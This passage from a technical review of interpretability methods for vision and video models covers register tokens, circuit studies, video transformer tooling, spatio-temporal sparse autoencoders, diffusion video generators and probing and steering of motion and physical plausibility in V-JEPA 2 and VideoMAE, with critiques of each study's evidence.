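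In *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, Jiang and Dravid (2025) traced the outliers in models such as CLIP and DINOv2 to a sparse set of neurons. They added one untrained token to an already trained model and moved these neurons' high activations onto it. The patches' attention and feature maps became cleaner, with results comparable to those of models trained with registers. This is strong evidence that the neurons create the outliers, because moving the activations also moves the outliers. The fix is practical for toolkit users because it needs only a hook and no retraining. It is less clear what the model computes with these tokens. In Lepori and colleagues' models, the objects' patches attend almost entirely to background tokens after layer 6, and the researchers suspect that these background tokens serve as registers.

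How a study defines outliers can affect its findings. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) counts the top 2% of token norms in each model as outliers. This makes models easy to compare, but it also guarantees that every model has outliers, so the cutoff alone can't show whether a model has the problem.

### How specific the circuits are

Language-model circuits have been explained in more detail than most image circuits. In the best-known example, GPT-2 Small completes a sentence about two people by naming the one mentioned only once. Researchers found attention heads that detect the repeated name, heads that suppress it and heads that copy the other name to the output. Among image circuits, only the curve and frequency detectors and the same-or-different judgement have been traced through a comparable sequence of steps. For the others, researchers have mostly located a concept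 or a piece of information and shown what happens when it is removed.

The range of behaviours is also narrow. Nearly all the cases involve image classification or CLIP, where researchers have a class score or a caption to measure. The table includes the class circuits of Żukowska and colleagues and the shortcuts that Kim and colleagues removed from sparse-feature circuits, both covered in earlier sections.

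| Behaviour | Model | Unit | Test | Images used to find it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting curves | InceptionV1 | Neuron | Detector rebuilt by hand | None for reading the weights |
| Detecting changes in texture | InceptionV1 | Neuron | Weights compared with responses to synthetic patterns | None for reading the weights |
| Recognising objects in composite images | InceptionV1, fine-tuned | Neuron | Connections cut | 25 per object |
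| Reading text on traffic lights | CLIP | Neuron | Circuit set to zero | 50 |
| Recognising several concepts in a photograph | Four convolutional networks, three transformers | Neuron | Circuits set to zero | 1 |
| Reading text on photographs | CLIP, five sizes | Head | Heads set to zero, attention reweighted | 10,000 to rank the heads |
| Recognising a class | Supervised ViT-B, CLIP ViT-B/32 | Edge | Edges patched | 128 per class |
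| Relying on a shortcut, such as graffiti on freight cars | ViT | Latent | One latent removed | 1 per class |
| Judging same or different | CLIP and DINOv2, fine-tuned | Head, subspace | Shape and colour swapped, direction added | 1,000 to score the heads |
| Grouping patches by object | DINOv2 | Subspace | Binding vectors shuffled | Photographs from ADE20K |
| Creating high-norm tokens | CLIP, DINOv2 | Neuron | Activity moved to an extra token | – |

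## Adapting the tools to video

Most of the methods so far deal with one image and at most a few hundred tokens. A video encoder runs much the same transformer on thousands of tokens, with time as a third axis. Hooks, patching and sparse autoencoders still apply, but the activations take far more memory, the tokens have a different layout, and many models have no CLS token.

### Tubelets and positions

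The public ViViT-B takes 32 frames of 224 × 224 pixels. According to Hugging Face's *Video Vision Transformer (ViViT)*, each tubelet covers 2 frames and 16 × 16 pixels, so a clip is split into 16 × 14 × 14 = 3,136 tubelets. The CLS token brings the total to 3,137 tokens, compared with 50 for an image in ViT-B/32. *Reweighting Framewise Attention in Video Transformers for Facial Expression Understanding* (2026) notes that time steps inside the model need not match frames. In ViViT-B, a heatmap for time step 5 covers frames 10 and 11, counting from zero.

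The starting vector for a tubelet is

z = E₁x₁ + E₂x₂ + p

where x₁ and x₂ are the pixels of the same square in the two frames, E₁ and E₂ are learned matrices, and p is a position vector. Arnab and colleagues initialised their models from an image model, which has a single matrix E. One option sets both E₁ and E₂ to E/2, so swapping the two frames leaves the token unchanged. Another sets one matrix to E and the other to zero, so the token ignores one frame. Either way, the model has to learn about motion within a tubelet during video training. A researcher can check the result by comparing E₁ with E₂. If they are nearly equal, the token hardly indicates which frame came first, and later layers can detect motion only by comparing time steps.

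ViViT's position vectors also start as copies of the image model's, repeated at every time step. V-JEPA 2.1 has no position vectors and instead encodes time, row and column by rotating numbers in each head's queries and keys, so the software needs the right rotation code. *V-JEPA 2.1 ViT-B/16 384*, a conversion by the Hugging Face user apiantonio, outputs T/2 × 24 × 24 tokens for a clip of T frames (18,432 tokens for 64 frames), with no CLS token.

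Frame sampling adds a preprocessing setting that images don't have. At 30 frames per second, 32 consecutive frames cover about one second. Sampling every other frame makes the 32 frames cover about two seconds, so movement appears twice as fast in the model's input. Hugging Face's example picks the starting frame at random, so two runs on the same file can use different frames unless the user fixes the random seed.

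### Joint and factorised attention

The public ViViT-B uses joint attention, in which every token can attend to every other. Arnab and colleagues also tested three designs that need less computation because they handle space and time separately. The table lists the number of attention weights per head in one layer for the clip described above.

| Design | What attends to what | Weights per head |
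|---|---|---|
| Joint | Every token to every token | 9.84 million |
| Factorised encoder | Tokens within a time step; a second encoder then compares one vector per time step | 0.62 million in the first encoder, under 300 in the second |
| Factorised self-attention | In each layer, tokens at the same time step, then tokens at the same place | 0.66 million |
| Factorised dot-product attention | Half the heads within a time step, the other half at the same place | 0.61 million or 0.05 million |

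The model's design limits where a mechanism can be. In a factorised encoder, the first encoder never compares time steps, so only the second can detect motion that spans several tubelets. In factorised self-attention, the temporal step connects only tokens at the same spatial position. No single head can follow a ball from one patch to another, because that takes both a temporal and a spatial step. Each layer of factorised self-attention also adds three terms to the residual stream instead of two, so a 12-layer model has 37 terms, compared with 25 in an ordinary ViT.

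Factorised self-attention has no CLS token, because it would have no clear place when the code rearranges tokens by space and time. Models without one often average the final tokens. Leaving out normalisation, the score for a class with weight row w is then

w · (1/N) Σ z_i = (1/N) Σ (w · z_i)

The logit lens is therefore better justified here than on the patches of an ordinary ViT, since every final token contributes directly to the class score. V-JEPA's usual readout is a separate attention-based pooler, which weights the tokens differently for each clip. A researcher can hold those weights fixed to split the score by token, but the result reflects the pooler as well as the encoder.

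### Memory

In ViViT-B, each head's attention pattern has 3,137² entries. With 12 heads and four bytes per entry, the patterns take 472 megabytes per layer, or 5.7 gigabytes for the whole model on one clip. In ViT-B/32, the patterns for one image take 1.4 megabytes across all layers. Saving the scores before softmax as well would double the amount. The residual stream takes only 9.6 megabytes per layer in ViViT-B because its size grows with the number of tokens rather than the square of that number.

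Running the model normally takes far less memory, because the code discards each layer's attention patterns before computing the next layer's. Hugging Face measured 716 megabytes for one clip, and 317 megabytes with fused attention, which never stores the full table. Fused attention is the default in recent versions, so anyone who wants attention patterns has to switch it off.

Few experiments need the whole table. In a classifier with a CLS token, the row for that token shows where the model gathers its evidence. The following code saves only that row and rearranges the tubelets into a grid, using the hook names from earlier:

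```python
rows = {}
def keep_cls(pattern, hook):   # clips x heads x 3,137 x 3,137
    rows[hook.name] = pattern[:, :, 0].clone().cpu()

model.run_with_hooks(clip, fwd_hooks=[
    (f"blocks.{i}.attn.hook_pattern", keep_cls) for i in range(12)])

name = "blocks.5.hook_resid_post"
_, cache = model.run_with_cache(clip, names_filter=name)
grid = cache[name][:, 1:].reshape(-1, 16, 14, 14, 768)  # time, row, column
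```

The saved rows take 1.8 megabytes per clip for all 12 layers, but the graphics card still has to hold one layer's full table while the model runs. For the 64-frame V-JEPA clip, that table would take about 16 gigabytes with 12 heads, so the researcher would have to compute it in pieces or use a shorter clip.

Storing activations to train a dictionary also takes much more space for video than for images. One layer of ViViT-B's residual stream for the 220,847 clips of Something-Something V2 would fill about 2.1 terabytes, more than ten times as much as one layer of ViT-B/32 for all of ImageNet.

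### What Prisma covers

Prisma supports ViViT and V-JEPA through HookedViT, so the same calls can cache and replace activations in both. The development thread mentioned earlier listed V-JEPA models that still needed converting, so users should run the output comparison before relying on a checkpoint.

Prisma's main release of sparse autoencoders covers CLIP and DINO, and the recently updated entries on its Hugging Face page are all for image models. The user wxhustc has publicly posted weights for some video generators as *EraseSAE Sparse Autoencoder Checkpoints*. These support removing nudity or a celebrity's likeness from generated clips, so they are not general dictionaries for exploring a video encoder.

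A user who starts from Prisma will probably have to build several things:

- Hook points for both attention steps, if the model factorises attention within each layer.
- A readout for V-JEPA or VideoMAE, which don't output class scores.
- Plots that put each token back on the right frames.
- Pairs of clips for patching. Removing an object from a photograph takes one inpainted image, but in a video the object has to disappear from every frame without flicker, and the two clips have to stay aligned in time.
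- A dictionary, and a way to feed it activations without storing them all.

Some researchers use custom code instead of the toolkits. For example, in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, Chereddy (2026) studied the public ViViT-B model with custom code that is available only on request.

### Concept discovery before sparse autoencoders

*Understanding Video Transformers via Universal Concept Discovery* (Kowal, Dave and colleagues, 2024) introduced an earlier method, Video Transformer Concept Discovery (VTCD). VTCD clusters the keys of one attention head within each video into connected regions of space and time. It then averages the vectors in each region and factorises the averages from 30 videos into a small set of concepts. Clustering the model's features worked better than cutting random boxes out of the video.

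Masking one concept at a time had little effect, because other heads carried similar information. VTCD instead masks many randomly chosen concepts at once, over thousands of trials, and scores each concept by how much performance dropped, on average, in the trials that masked it. This ranking predicted the effect of removing concepts much better than a ranking based on masking them one at a time. It also did better than a gradient method on an action classifier, though not clearly on an object-tracking model.

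Kowal and colleagues compared four models trained on different tasks. Early layers divided the clip by position and time, middle layers followed objects, and later layers represented events such as an object leaving a hand. They found 40 sets of four concepts, one from each model, that overlapped by 17.1% on average, compared with 0.6% for all possible sets. The gap is partly due to the search, which kept only concepts that overlapped by more than 15%. Counting how many matches arise by chance would be more informative.

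Removing a third of the heads from a VideoMAE classifier, chosen by the same ranking method, raised accuracy on six classes of spills from 37.1% to 41.4% and cut computation by a third. But the ranking used those same six classes, so some of the removed heads may have helped classify the other 168.

VTCD's concepts are regions shared across a few dozen videos, and masking a concept deletes whole tokens within a head. Sparse autoencoders allow finer edits because several latents can be active on one token.

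### Sparse codes that flicker

In *Interpreting Video Representations with Spatio-Temporal Sparse Autoencoders*, Dokme and Vishwanath (2026) trained dictionaries on two encoders. DINOv2, an image model, produced 16 frames of 256 patches per clip, while VideoMAE, a video model, produced 8 time steps of 196 patches. For each encoder, they used 10,000 clips from Something-Something V2, where the camera mostly stays still, and also tested Kinetics-400, which has more varied scenes and more camera movement. The dictionaries had 6,144 latents, and Top-K kept 64 active per token.

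An ordinary sparse autoencoder encodes each patch separately, so nothing encourages it to use the same latents from one frame to the next. Dokme and Vishwanath measured this by lag-1 autocorrelation, the correlation between activations at the same position in consecutive time steps. It was 0.435 for DINOv2's raw activations and 0.277 for the latents. They attribute the drop to Top-K, which keeps only the 64 latents with the largest pre-activations. If two latents have pre-activations of 1.02 and 1.00 and only the larger makes the top 64, reversing those values in the next frame switches one latent off and the other on, although the raw activation has hardly changed.

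The explanation is plausible, but their test of it is indirect. They replaced Top-K with sparsemax, which gradually reduces small values to zero. At the softest setting they tried, only about 20 latents were active and the reconstruction was worse than predicting the average activation. A ReLU autoencoder with 64 active latents would be a better comparison.

#### Losses that link patches

Their remedy adds a contrastive loss. If z(t, p) is the code for patch p at time t, the temporal version is

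L_temp = −average of log [ exp(s⁺/τ) / Σ exp(s/τ) ]

Here s⁺ is the cosine similarity between z(t, p) and z(t+1, p). The sum covers that pair and the pairs of z(t, p) with other patches in the batch. The temperature τ, usually 0.1, controls how strongly the loss responds to differences in similarity. At τ = 0.1, with one other patch at a similarity of 0.3, the loss is 0.31 if s⁺ is 0.4 and 0.007 if s⁺ is 0.8. Without the other patches, the autoencoder could minimize the loss by giving every patch the same code.

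The full loss is the usual reconstruction loss plus λ · L_temp. Dokme and Vishwanath also tried three variations:

- "Separate" adds a second contrastive loss between horizontal neighbours in the same frame.
- "Raster" lists all the patches row by row and frame by frame, then applies one loss to adjacent patches in the list.
- The Matryoshka version requires the first 20% of the latents to reconstruct the activation by themselves, and can be combined with the temporal or separate loss.

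The table shows the results for DINOv2 on Something-Something V2. Action accuracy comes from a linear probe trained on the latents.

| Dictionary | Explained variance | Lag-1 autocorrelation | Action accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw activations) | – | 0.435 | 17.4% |
| Standard | 45.4% | 0.277 | 19.1% |
| Temporal | 32.0% | 0.299 | 20.2% |
| Separate | 31.8% | 0.290 | 20.2% |
| Raster | 41.8% | 0.306 | 18.3% |
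| Temporal + Matryoshka | 33.4% | 0.360 | 20.4% |
| Separate + Matryoshka | 31.0% | 0.358 | 19.7% |
| Temporal + Matryoshka, tuned for coherence | 28.1% | 0.462 | 20.0% |

The temporal loss alone recovers little of the lost correlation. The large gains come with the Matryoshka version, which also replaces Top-K with BatchTopK. If Top-K causes the flicker, the switch to BatchTopK could account for part of the gain. Testing a Matryoshka dictionary without a contrastive loss would show how much.

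The raster result also casts doubt on the role of time. Of the 4,095 adjacent pairs in a DINOv2 clip, only 15 cross from one frame to the next, and those link the bottom-right patch of one frame to the top-left patch of the next. Yet raster matched the temporal loss on lag-1 autocorrelation, which suggests that making neighbouring patches within a frame more alike also makes the codes more stable over time.

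All these dictionaries lose a lot of information. The standard one explains 45.4% of the variance, while the much larger DINOv2 dictionary in *Into the Rabbit Hull* explained over 88% on images, with eight active latents. A dictionary that misses more than half the variance is a poor basis for replacing a model's activations.

Dokme and Vishwanath also tried smoothing the standard codes after training, and report that accuracy fell to 7–8%. They conclude that smoothing helps coherence but ruins the features. But the best smoothed version reached a lag-1 autocorrelation of only 0.280, and the others fell to 0.210 and 0.150. Averaging each code with the previous ones would normally raise the correlation, so these baselines may contain a mistake.

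#### Actions and retrieval

The separate version with a stronger contrastive loss had the best action accuracy, 21.3%. That is 3.9 points above raw DINOv2, but the standard dictionary accounts for 1.7 of those points. The standard and temporal dictionaries differ by 1.1 points, or about 22 of the roughly 2,000 test clips. A similar gap appeared with twice as much data, so it is probably real but small. For VideoMAE, the best dictionary raised accuracy from 29.2% to 32.4%, and the contrastive loss made almost no difference.

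Higher accuracy doesn't show that the dictionary's directions are meaningful. Training only the encoder, with the decoder frozen at random directions, gave 19.6% accuracy, compared with 19.7% for a learned decoder.

For retrieval, they trained a linear map from video features to CLIP's text embeddings of the action descriptions. The table gives the share of queries whose top result was correct.

| Features | DINOv2 | VideoMAE |
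|---|---|---|
| Raw activations | 4.6% | 13.4% |
| Reconstructed activations | 5.4% | 15.2% |
| Standard latents | 13.0% | 25.6% |
| Best contrastive latents | 13.1% | 25.1% |

The gains are large, but they come from the standard autoencoder. Reconstructions with the original 768 dimensions also beat the raw activations, so Dokme and Vishwanath argue that the extra width of the code doesn't explain the gains. But the reconstructions keep only about a tenth of the gain for DINOv2 and a seventh for VideoMAE, so most of the benefit depends on giving the linear map 6,144 inputs. A random sparse code of the same width would be a useful comparison.

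They also removed the ten latents with the largest probe weights. Accuracy fell from 20.2% to 10.9% for the temporal dictionary and from 19.1% to 18.1% for the standard one, while removing ten random latents did not lower it. They conclude that contrastive training concentrates information about actions in a few latents. But removing the top 100 left the temporal dictionary at 16.1%, higher than after removing ten. Large positive and negative weights probably balance one another, so removing a few can lower the probe's accuracy without removing much information. The researchers also chose the checkpoints that were most sensitive to this test. The test changed only the probe's input, so it doesn't show what DINOv2 itself uses.

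### A score that depends on the judge

Pach and colleagues usually used a separate encoder to measure similarity when computing the monosemanticity score. Dokme and Vishwanath first used the encoder under study, and VideoMAE's latents scored about 0.97 while DINOv2's scored 0.32 to 0.37. When they used CLIP instead to measure the similarity of the clips, both models' latents scored about 0.68.

The score is a weighted average of similarities, so if an encoder places nearly all clips close together, even a meaningless latent gets a high score. For example, if random pairs of clips have an average similarity of 0.96 in one encoder and 0.30 in another, a latent that responds at random scores about 0.96 in the first and 0.30 in the second. Scores from two encoders are therefore comparable only if the same judge measures both.

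Dokme and Vishwanath need a baseline to support their conclusion that the two encoders' latents are equally monosemantic. All 12 dictionaries scored between 0.668 and 0.683 when CLIP was used to measure similarity, which may just be close to CLIP's average similarity for any two clips. Subtracting the score for randomly reassigned activations would show whether the dictionaries score above chance.

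### When the camera moves

The temporal loss pairs the same grid position in consecutive frames. With a fixed camera, most positions show the same surface in both frames. But if the camera pans and shifts the picture by 14 pixels, the width of one DINOv2 patch, the loss pairs each patch with its neighbour's content.

Dokme and Vishwanath suggest that this explains their weaker results on Kinetics-400, where the standard dictionary lowered DINOv2's accuracy from 33.3% to 28.3% and the temporal one lowered it to 30.5%. Their numbers don't fit that explanation well. The five-point drop came with the standard dictionary, which doesn't pair patches, and the temporal loss recovered 2.2 points of it, twice its gain on Something-Something V2.

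Lag-1 autocorrelation has the same limitation as the loss. When a ball rolls across the picture, an accurate "ball" latent should switch off in one place and on in another, which lowers the score, while a latent that spreads over the whole path would score higher. So a score above the raw activations' 0.435 isn't clearly an improvement. The dictionary may be smoothing away changes the encoder represents. Optical flow, which estimates where each point moves between frames, could supply better pairs for both training and testing. Dokme and Vishwanath avoided it to keep the method independent of other models.

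Depth and training also affect whether the temporal loss helps. At DINOv2's eighth layer (layer 7, counting from zero), it reduced action accuracy from 11.3% to 2.4%. For VideoMAE, it had little effect at any of the three layers tested. An ordinary dictionary is therefore a sensible starting point for a video encoder, with the temporal loss added only if flicker is a problem.

### Video generators

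A diffusion model generates a video by starting from noise and gradually removing it, often over about 50 steps. It runs the same network at every step, so each activation is identified by its step as well as its layer and token. Many generators also run the network both with and without the prompt, as *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) explains, so a hook has to distinguish between the two runs.

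*Attention of a Kiss* (2025) presents a tool with a web interface for viewing attention maps from Wan 2.1, an open video generator. The model's small version has 30 layers with 12 attention heads each, so each word of the prompt has 360 maps per denoising step, or 18,000 over 50 steps. The default view averages the maps within each step and shows how attention to a word develops from a blur into a definite shape. Averaging makes the maps manageable to browse but can hide a single head that behaves differently.

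Training a sparse autoencoder on a diffusion model requires choosing how to handle the denoising steps. *SharedSAE* (2026) reviews the options for image generators, where researchers have trained a separate dictionary for each step, pooled all the steps into one dictionary, or given the dictionary the step as an extra input. *SharedSAE* learns one dictionary for several blocks and every step, while *CASL* (2026) trains on activations from a fixed step. Separate dictionaries can follow the change from rough layout to fine detail, but the latents in one don't automatically correspond to those in another. A pooled dictionary uses the same latents at every step, though a latent's meaning may change between steps.

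*EraseSAE* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) builds a dictionary for removing a chosen concept from video. Its encoder uses convolutions, so each code also depends on neighbouring positions in the frame. It keeps the latents with the highest peak activation anywhere in the frame and zeroes the rest everywhere, rather than choosing latents separately for each token. One group of latents represents the scene and another represents the target concepts. During training, the generator's attention to the concept's name marks where each group should be active.

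To find the latents to suppress, Wang and colleagues compare prompts with and without the concept. They then compute a new mask at every denoising step, because the features change too much to reuse one mask. They report 34.5% better erasure accuracy than the strongest alternative, and 8.3% better structural similarity, which measures how well the rest of the picture is preserved. The dictionary is less suited to discovery, since the user has to name the concepts before training. Training also penalises changes in the scene latents between consecutive frames at the same position, so a moving camera causes the same problem as before.

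Patching is harder in a generator because an edit at one step changes the input to every later step. Measuring the effect on that step's output takes little compute, but later steps may undo the edit. Measuring the effect on the finished video requires running the remaining steps, and the small Wan model's 360 heads give 18,000 combinations of head and step to test. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* (2026) therefore uses attribution patching, which estimates the effects from gradients.

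The researcher also has to decide what to measure, since a generator has no class score. *Why Do Video Diffusion Models Violate Physics?* notes that no single part of the model's output represents an object's speed or direction, and restricts its measure to the region that contains the object. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, trained a model to answer questions about an image generator's activations. Attribution patching through the answering model's output identifies components that contribute to an attribute named in words. With a version for video, a researcher could ask which way a ball is moving, although a wrong answer might come from the answering model and not the generator.

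A video generator normally starts from noise, so studying a real video requires first finding noise that roughly reproduces it. *MotionEnhancer* (2026) does this by running the generation process backwards for five steps, then runs it forwards and records the attention. The regenerated clip may differ from the original, so a researcher should compare the two before interpreting the attention maps. *MotionEnhancer* also averages attention over layers and steps, so its maps don't show at which layer or step a pattern arose. *Controlling Motion Transfer in Diffusion Transformers via Attention Heads* (2026) keeps the heads separate and converts each head's attention between frames into a map of displacements, which a researcher can compare directly with the motion in the video.

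## Locating motion and action outcomes in video models

A video encoder has to represent how things move as well as what they are. Joseph, Garrido and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models*, looked for that information in three sizes of V-JEPA 2 and in VideoMAE-v2, the successor to VideoMAE. They probed every layer, compared the probes' directions, and then changed the models' attention and activations. Chereddy studied the narrower question of whether ViViT represents how an action ends.

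### A jump at one third of the depth

Joseph and colleagues started with IntPhys, a benchmark of rendered scenes in matched pairs. Each pair has one physically possible clip and one impossible clip, in which an object vanishes, a cube turns into a cone or a path suddenly reverses. The two clips diverge at a single frame, so colours and textures provide little information about which one is impossible.

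For each layer, the researchers averaged a clip's tokens into one vector and trained a linear probe to label the clip possible or impossible. In all three sizes of V-JEPA 2, accuracy stayed near 50% in the early layers and then jumped to between 85% and 95% about a third of the way through. They named this region, which lies around layer 8 in the 24-layer V-JEPA 2 Large, the Physics Emergence Zone. Accuracy peaked in the middle third of the network and fell towards the output. The largest VideoMAE-v2 had a similar jump, but the smaller versions did not reliably show one.

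The performance of an attention-based probe that receives the tokens separately jumped at the same depth, so averaging the tokens doesn't explain the pattern. Probes for counting objects, classifying ImageNet images and recognising actions showed no such jump, but a probe for detecting shuffled frames did. This is good evidence that the jump is related to the order of events and doesn't occur for every task at that depth.

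A linear probe shows where information becomes easy to read, but the model may have it earlier. The researchers also trained a new V-JEPA predictor on each layer's output and tested whether its prediction error was higher for impossible events than for possible ones. The middle layers worked best, but even layer 0 did well, probably because the predictor can compute what the encoder has not yet made explicit.

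### Speed, direction and acceleration

To separate the parts of motion, Joseph and colleagues rendered 392 clips of a ball rolling across a floor, seen from above, with eight directions, seven speeds and seven starting positions for each combination. Speed r and direction θ together give the ball's velocity:

v_x = r cos θ, v_y = r sin θ

Speed was readable from the earliest layers, but direction became reliably readable only at the jump.

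V-JEPA 2 Large carries partial information about the direction of motion before the jump between layers 7 and 8. In early layers, each piece of this information is tied to one place in the frame, and a probe on the averaged tokens can combine the pieces with moderate success. Between layers 7 and 8, it becomes possible to read the direction from a single patch, and a probe trained on one half of the frame begins to work on the other half. The jump therefore looks more like a change from a local code to one that all patches share than like the first computation of direction.

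Some of the early success may come from the ball's position rather than its motion. A ball rolling to the right is, on average, further right during the clip than one rolling to the left. With these speeds and starting positions, the ball's average position alone would explain about a third of the variance in cos θ if the ball stays in view. *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) reports the same problem with other clips. Linear probes read motion direction from four encoders, including the image model SigLIP, with 96% to 99% accuracy, but the object's position at the first time step was enough to solve the task. Position can't explain the R² of 0.97 that V-JEPA 2 reaches on the rolling balls, but it could explain much of the weaker signal before the jump.

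Acceleration was also readable early, and Joseph and colleagues conclude that the model doesn't derive it from velocity. Their clips can't support that conclusion because every ball in the acceleration set starts at rest and speeds up at a constant rate a. Its average speed over a clip of length T is therefore aT/2, so a probe that reads average speed would predict acceleration perfectly. Using balls with different starting speeds would distinguish acceleration from average speed.

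On CLEVRER, a dataset of scenes with several moving objects, direction became easier to read at the same depth. The signal was much weaker, though, and velocity probes for individual objects stayed below an R² of about 0.4.

### Do plausibility and direction share a subspace?

Plausibility and direction become readable at the same depth, so the model might use one to judge the other. A physics engine works this way, with one stored velocity that serves every calculation. Joseph and colleagues tested this by comparing the subspaces that the two sets of probes use. If Q_A and Q_B are matrices whose columns are perpendicular unit vectors spanning subspaces A and B,

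overlap = ‖Q_Aᵀ Q_B‖² / (dimension of B)

which is the share of B that lies inside A. A random subspace A of dimension k in a space of dimension d gives an overlap of k/d on average.

At layer 8, the direction probes spanned 136 of the 1,024 dimensions and contained 12.9% of the plausibility subspace. A random subspace of that size would contain 13.3%. The speed probes spanned 28 dimensions and contained 3.0%, against 2.7% for a random subspace.

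The researchers also report average angles of 69° to 83° between the subspaces. These angles mostly reflect the number of dimensions, since a random vector lies about 69° from a 136-dimensional subspace of this space. In the last four layers, the direction subspace has 400 dimensions and the angle drops to 52°, but the overlap is still at chance level.

Chance-level overlap shows that the two probes don't use the same directions in activation space. Joseph and colleagues also conclude that the model doesn't reuse motion direction to judge plausibility, but this doesn't follow from the overlap. A layer could detect a sudden reversal by comparing motion directions and write the result to an unrelated part of the residual stream. The input and output would then be perpendicular even though one produced the other. A direct test would be to remove the motion-direction subspace at layer 8 and probe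 for plausibility in later layers.

### Suppressing local attention

Inside the zone, some attention heads attend mainly to nearby patches and time steps, while others attend far away. Elsewhere the heads are more alike. To test whether the local attention matters, Joseph and colleagues blocked it only in the zone's layers. They zeroed each token's attention to all tokens within s patches or t time steps, then rescaled the remaining weights. A clip has eight time steps of 14 × 14 patches.

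| Attention blocked | Direction (R²) | IntPhys | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 78.3% | 33.7% |
| Within 3 patches | 0.95 | 67.2% | 33.3% |
| Within 7 patches | 0.93 | 62.2% | 33.5% |
| Within 1 time step | 0.94 | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Within 3 time steps | 0.83 | 51.9% | 30.3% |
| 3 patches and 1 time step combined | 0.14 | 61.7% | 33.1% |
| 13 patches and 6 time steps combined | below 0 | 50.8% | 11.2% |

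The combined mask seems to block tokens that are close in either space or time, since it damages direction far more than either mask alone. Direction is lost only when a patch can attend to neither nearby places nor nearby times. This is the study's strongest causal result, because moderate masks destroy direction but leave ImageNet accuracy almost unchanged.

The table only partly supports Joseph and colleagues' conclusion that plausibility and direction rely on the same local attention. Blocking three time steps reduces plausibility almost to chance, while direction keeps an R² of 0.83. The smaller combined mask nearly eliminates direction but leaves plausibility at 61.7%. Both tasks depend on attention in these layers, but they may depend on different heads.

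The time mask also blocks attention within each frame, because tokens in the same frame are zero time steps apart. Blocking three time steps therefore leaves only 31% of the token pairs. ImageNet is not an ideal control either, because classifying a still image requires no information about time. Recognising actions or counting objects in video would be better controls, since neither task showed the jump. Applying the same masks to earlier or later layers would show whether their effect is specific to the zone.

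### A ring of directions

Many hidden units in the MLPs at the end of the zone respond to direction. Joseph and colleagues described each unit's activation y by

y = β₀ + β_c cos θ + β_s sin θ

The unit responds most at the angle of the vector (β_c, β_s), which is 45° if the two values are equal and positive. The units' preferred angles cover the full circle, and plotting each unit as the point (β_c, β_s) gives a ring. At layer 0 the same plot is disordered, and speed produces no ring at any depth. The researchers compare these units to neurons in the primate visual cortex, whose preferred directions also cover the full circle.

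Joseph and colleagues favour a polar code, which stores speed and direction separately, over a Cartesian code, which stores v_x and v_y, because speed becomes readable before direction. The ring doesn't distinguish between the two, since a Cartesian code could also produce one. If each hidden unit adds v_x and v_y in its own proportions, each has a preferred direction, and enough units will cover the circle. Changing the speed would distinguish the codes, because the response to direction grows in proportion to speed in a Cartesian code but stays the same in a polar code.

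### Steering the direction

Next, Joseph and colleagues tried to change the direction that a probe reads from layer 8. Changing the ring alone had little effect, so they looked for other features that encode direction. They trained a probe to predict sin θ and cos θ, removed its two weight vectors from the activations, trained a new probe on the rest, and repeated this until the probes failed. By this count, 40 to 50 features encode direction in the zone, and up to 80 do near the output.

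To steer a clip, they changed its activation within the subspace of all these probes so that every probe gave the target angle. Using all the probes brought the error below 0.5°, while using only one left it above 80°. Redundancy can explain the gap. Suppose 20 directions each encode the angle, and a later computation averages them as vectors. Turning one from 0° to 90° moves the average by only 3°, because the other 19 still encode 0°.

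The 0.5° figure is weaker evidence of successful steering if the same probes steered the clip and measured the result, because the method solves for an activation on which those probes agree. A stricter test in the study's appendix trained the steering probes on 240 clips and a separate probe on the remaining 103. When all clips were steered towards 90°, the separate probe's error fell from 82.9° to 11.9° with 20 steering probes, but stayed above 50° with one to five.

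Even this test shows only that steering can change the direction that a linear probe decodes, not that V-JEPA 2 uses the changed direction. V-JEPA 2 comes with a predictor, so a researcher could next test this by passing it the steered activations and checking whether the ball's predicted position changes.

#### How many dimensions does direction need?

Repeated probing can overstate the number of dimensions that carry a signal. Suppose a single direction u carries the signal and noise tilts a probe's weights 45° away from u. Removing the weights' direction from the activations leaves 71% of the signal's strength. The next probe may still read the signal well, in which case the method counts one dimension as two or more.

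A different choice of what to remove would give a far lower count. The direction probes minimise squared error, so their success depends on how the activations covary with sin θ and cos θ. These covariances are two vectors, and once both are removed, no linear probe can do better on the same clips than predicting the average.

Steering could also take fewer dimensions. Subtracting the average activation for balls moving at 270° and adding the average for 90° uses a single vector. On average, this must shift the output of any linear probe that reads both groups accurately by the right amount. The claim that direction is hard to steer with few dimensions therefore applies to steering along probe weights, and may not hold for other methods.

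The counts are unstable. At layer 8, the steering experiment ran out of signal after 25 probes, while the overlap analysis implies 68. The count is exactly 400 dimensions in each of the last four layers, which looks like a limit on the number of probes. The conference abstract of *Interpreting Physics in Video World Models* nevertheless says that direction needs orders of magnitude more dimensions than steering in language models. That comparison is also uneven, because the language-model studies measured the model's text output.

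### Steering plausibility

*Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors* (Alam, 2026) reports that a single direction is enough to steer plausibility in VideoMAE-base, a 12-layer model. Alam trained a probe on IntPhys at layer 5, scaled its weight vector to length 1, and added α times this unit vector to every token. At α = 5, the probability of "impossible" rose to 1, and at α = −5 it fell to 0.

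The same layer 5 probe was used to measure the outcome. Adding αw/‖w‖ to every token raises that probe's score by α‖w‖, so a large enough α will push any clip to either answer, even if the probe was trained on random labels.

Alam also added the vector at each layer in turn, which changed the answer at layers 0 to 5 but never at layers 6 to 11. The answer was measured at layer 5, so changes at later layers couldn't affect it, and the boundary doesn't locate the physics representation as intended. If the answer had been measured at layer 9, the boundary would have moved to layer 9.

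The probing results give little sign of a zone, since accuracy was 70.1% at layer 5 and 69.8% at layer 0, with no jump between them. Joseph and colleagues similarly found that small VideoMAE-v2 models lack a reliable jump. Alam defines the zone as the layers within five percentage points of the best accuracy, which would include layer 11 at 66.0%, but then keeps only layers 5, 0 and 1.

Even the 70% is doubtful, because when a probe scored below 50% on the validation clips, Alam reversed its sign and reported 100% minus the score. With about 60 clips per fold, a probe that guesses would then average around 55%. The splits balanced the two classes but may not have kept matched clips together, which could inflate the score even more. A probe that has memorised one clip as "possible" will give the same answer for its near-identical impossible twin. Reversing the sign counts such errors as correct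 answers, and could do so at every layer.

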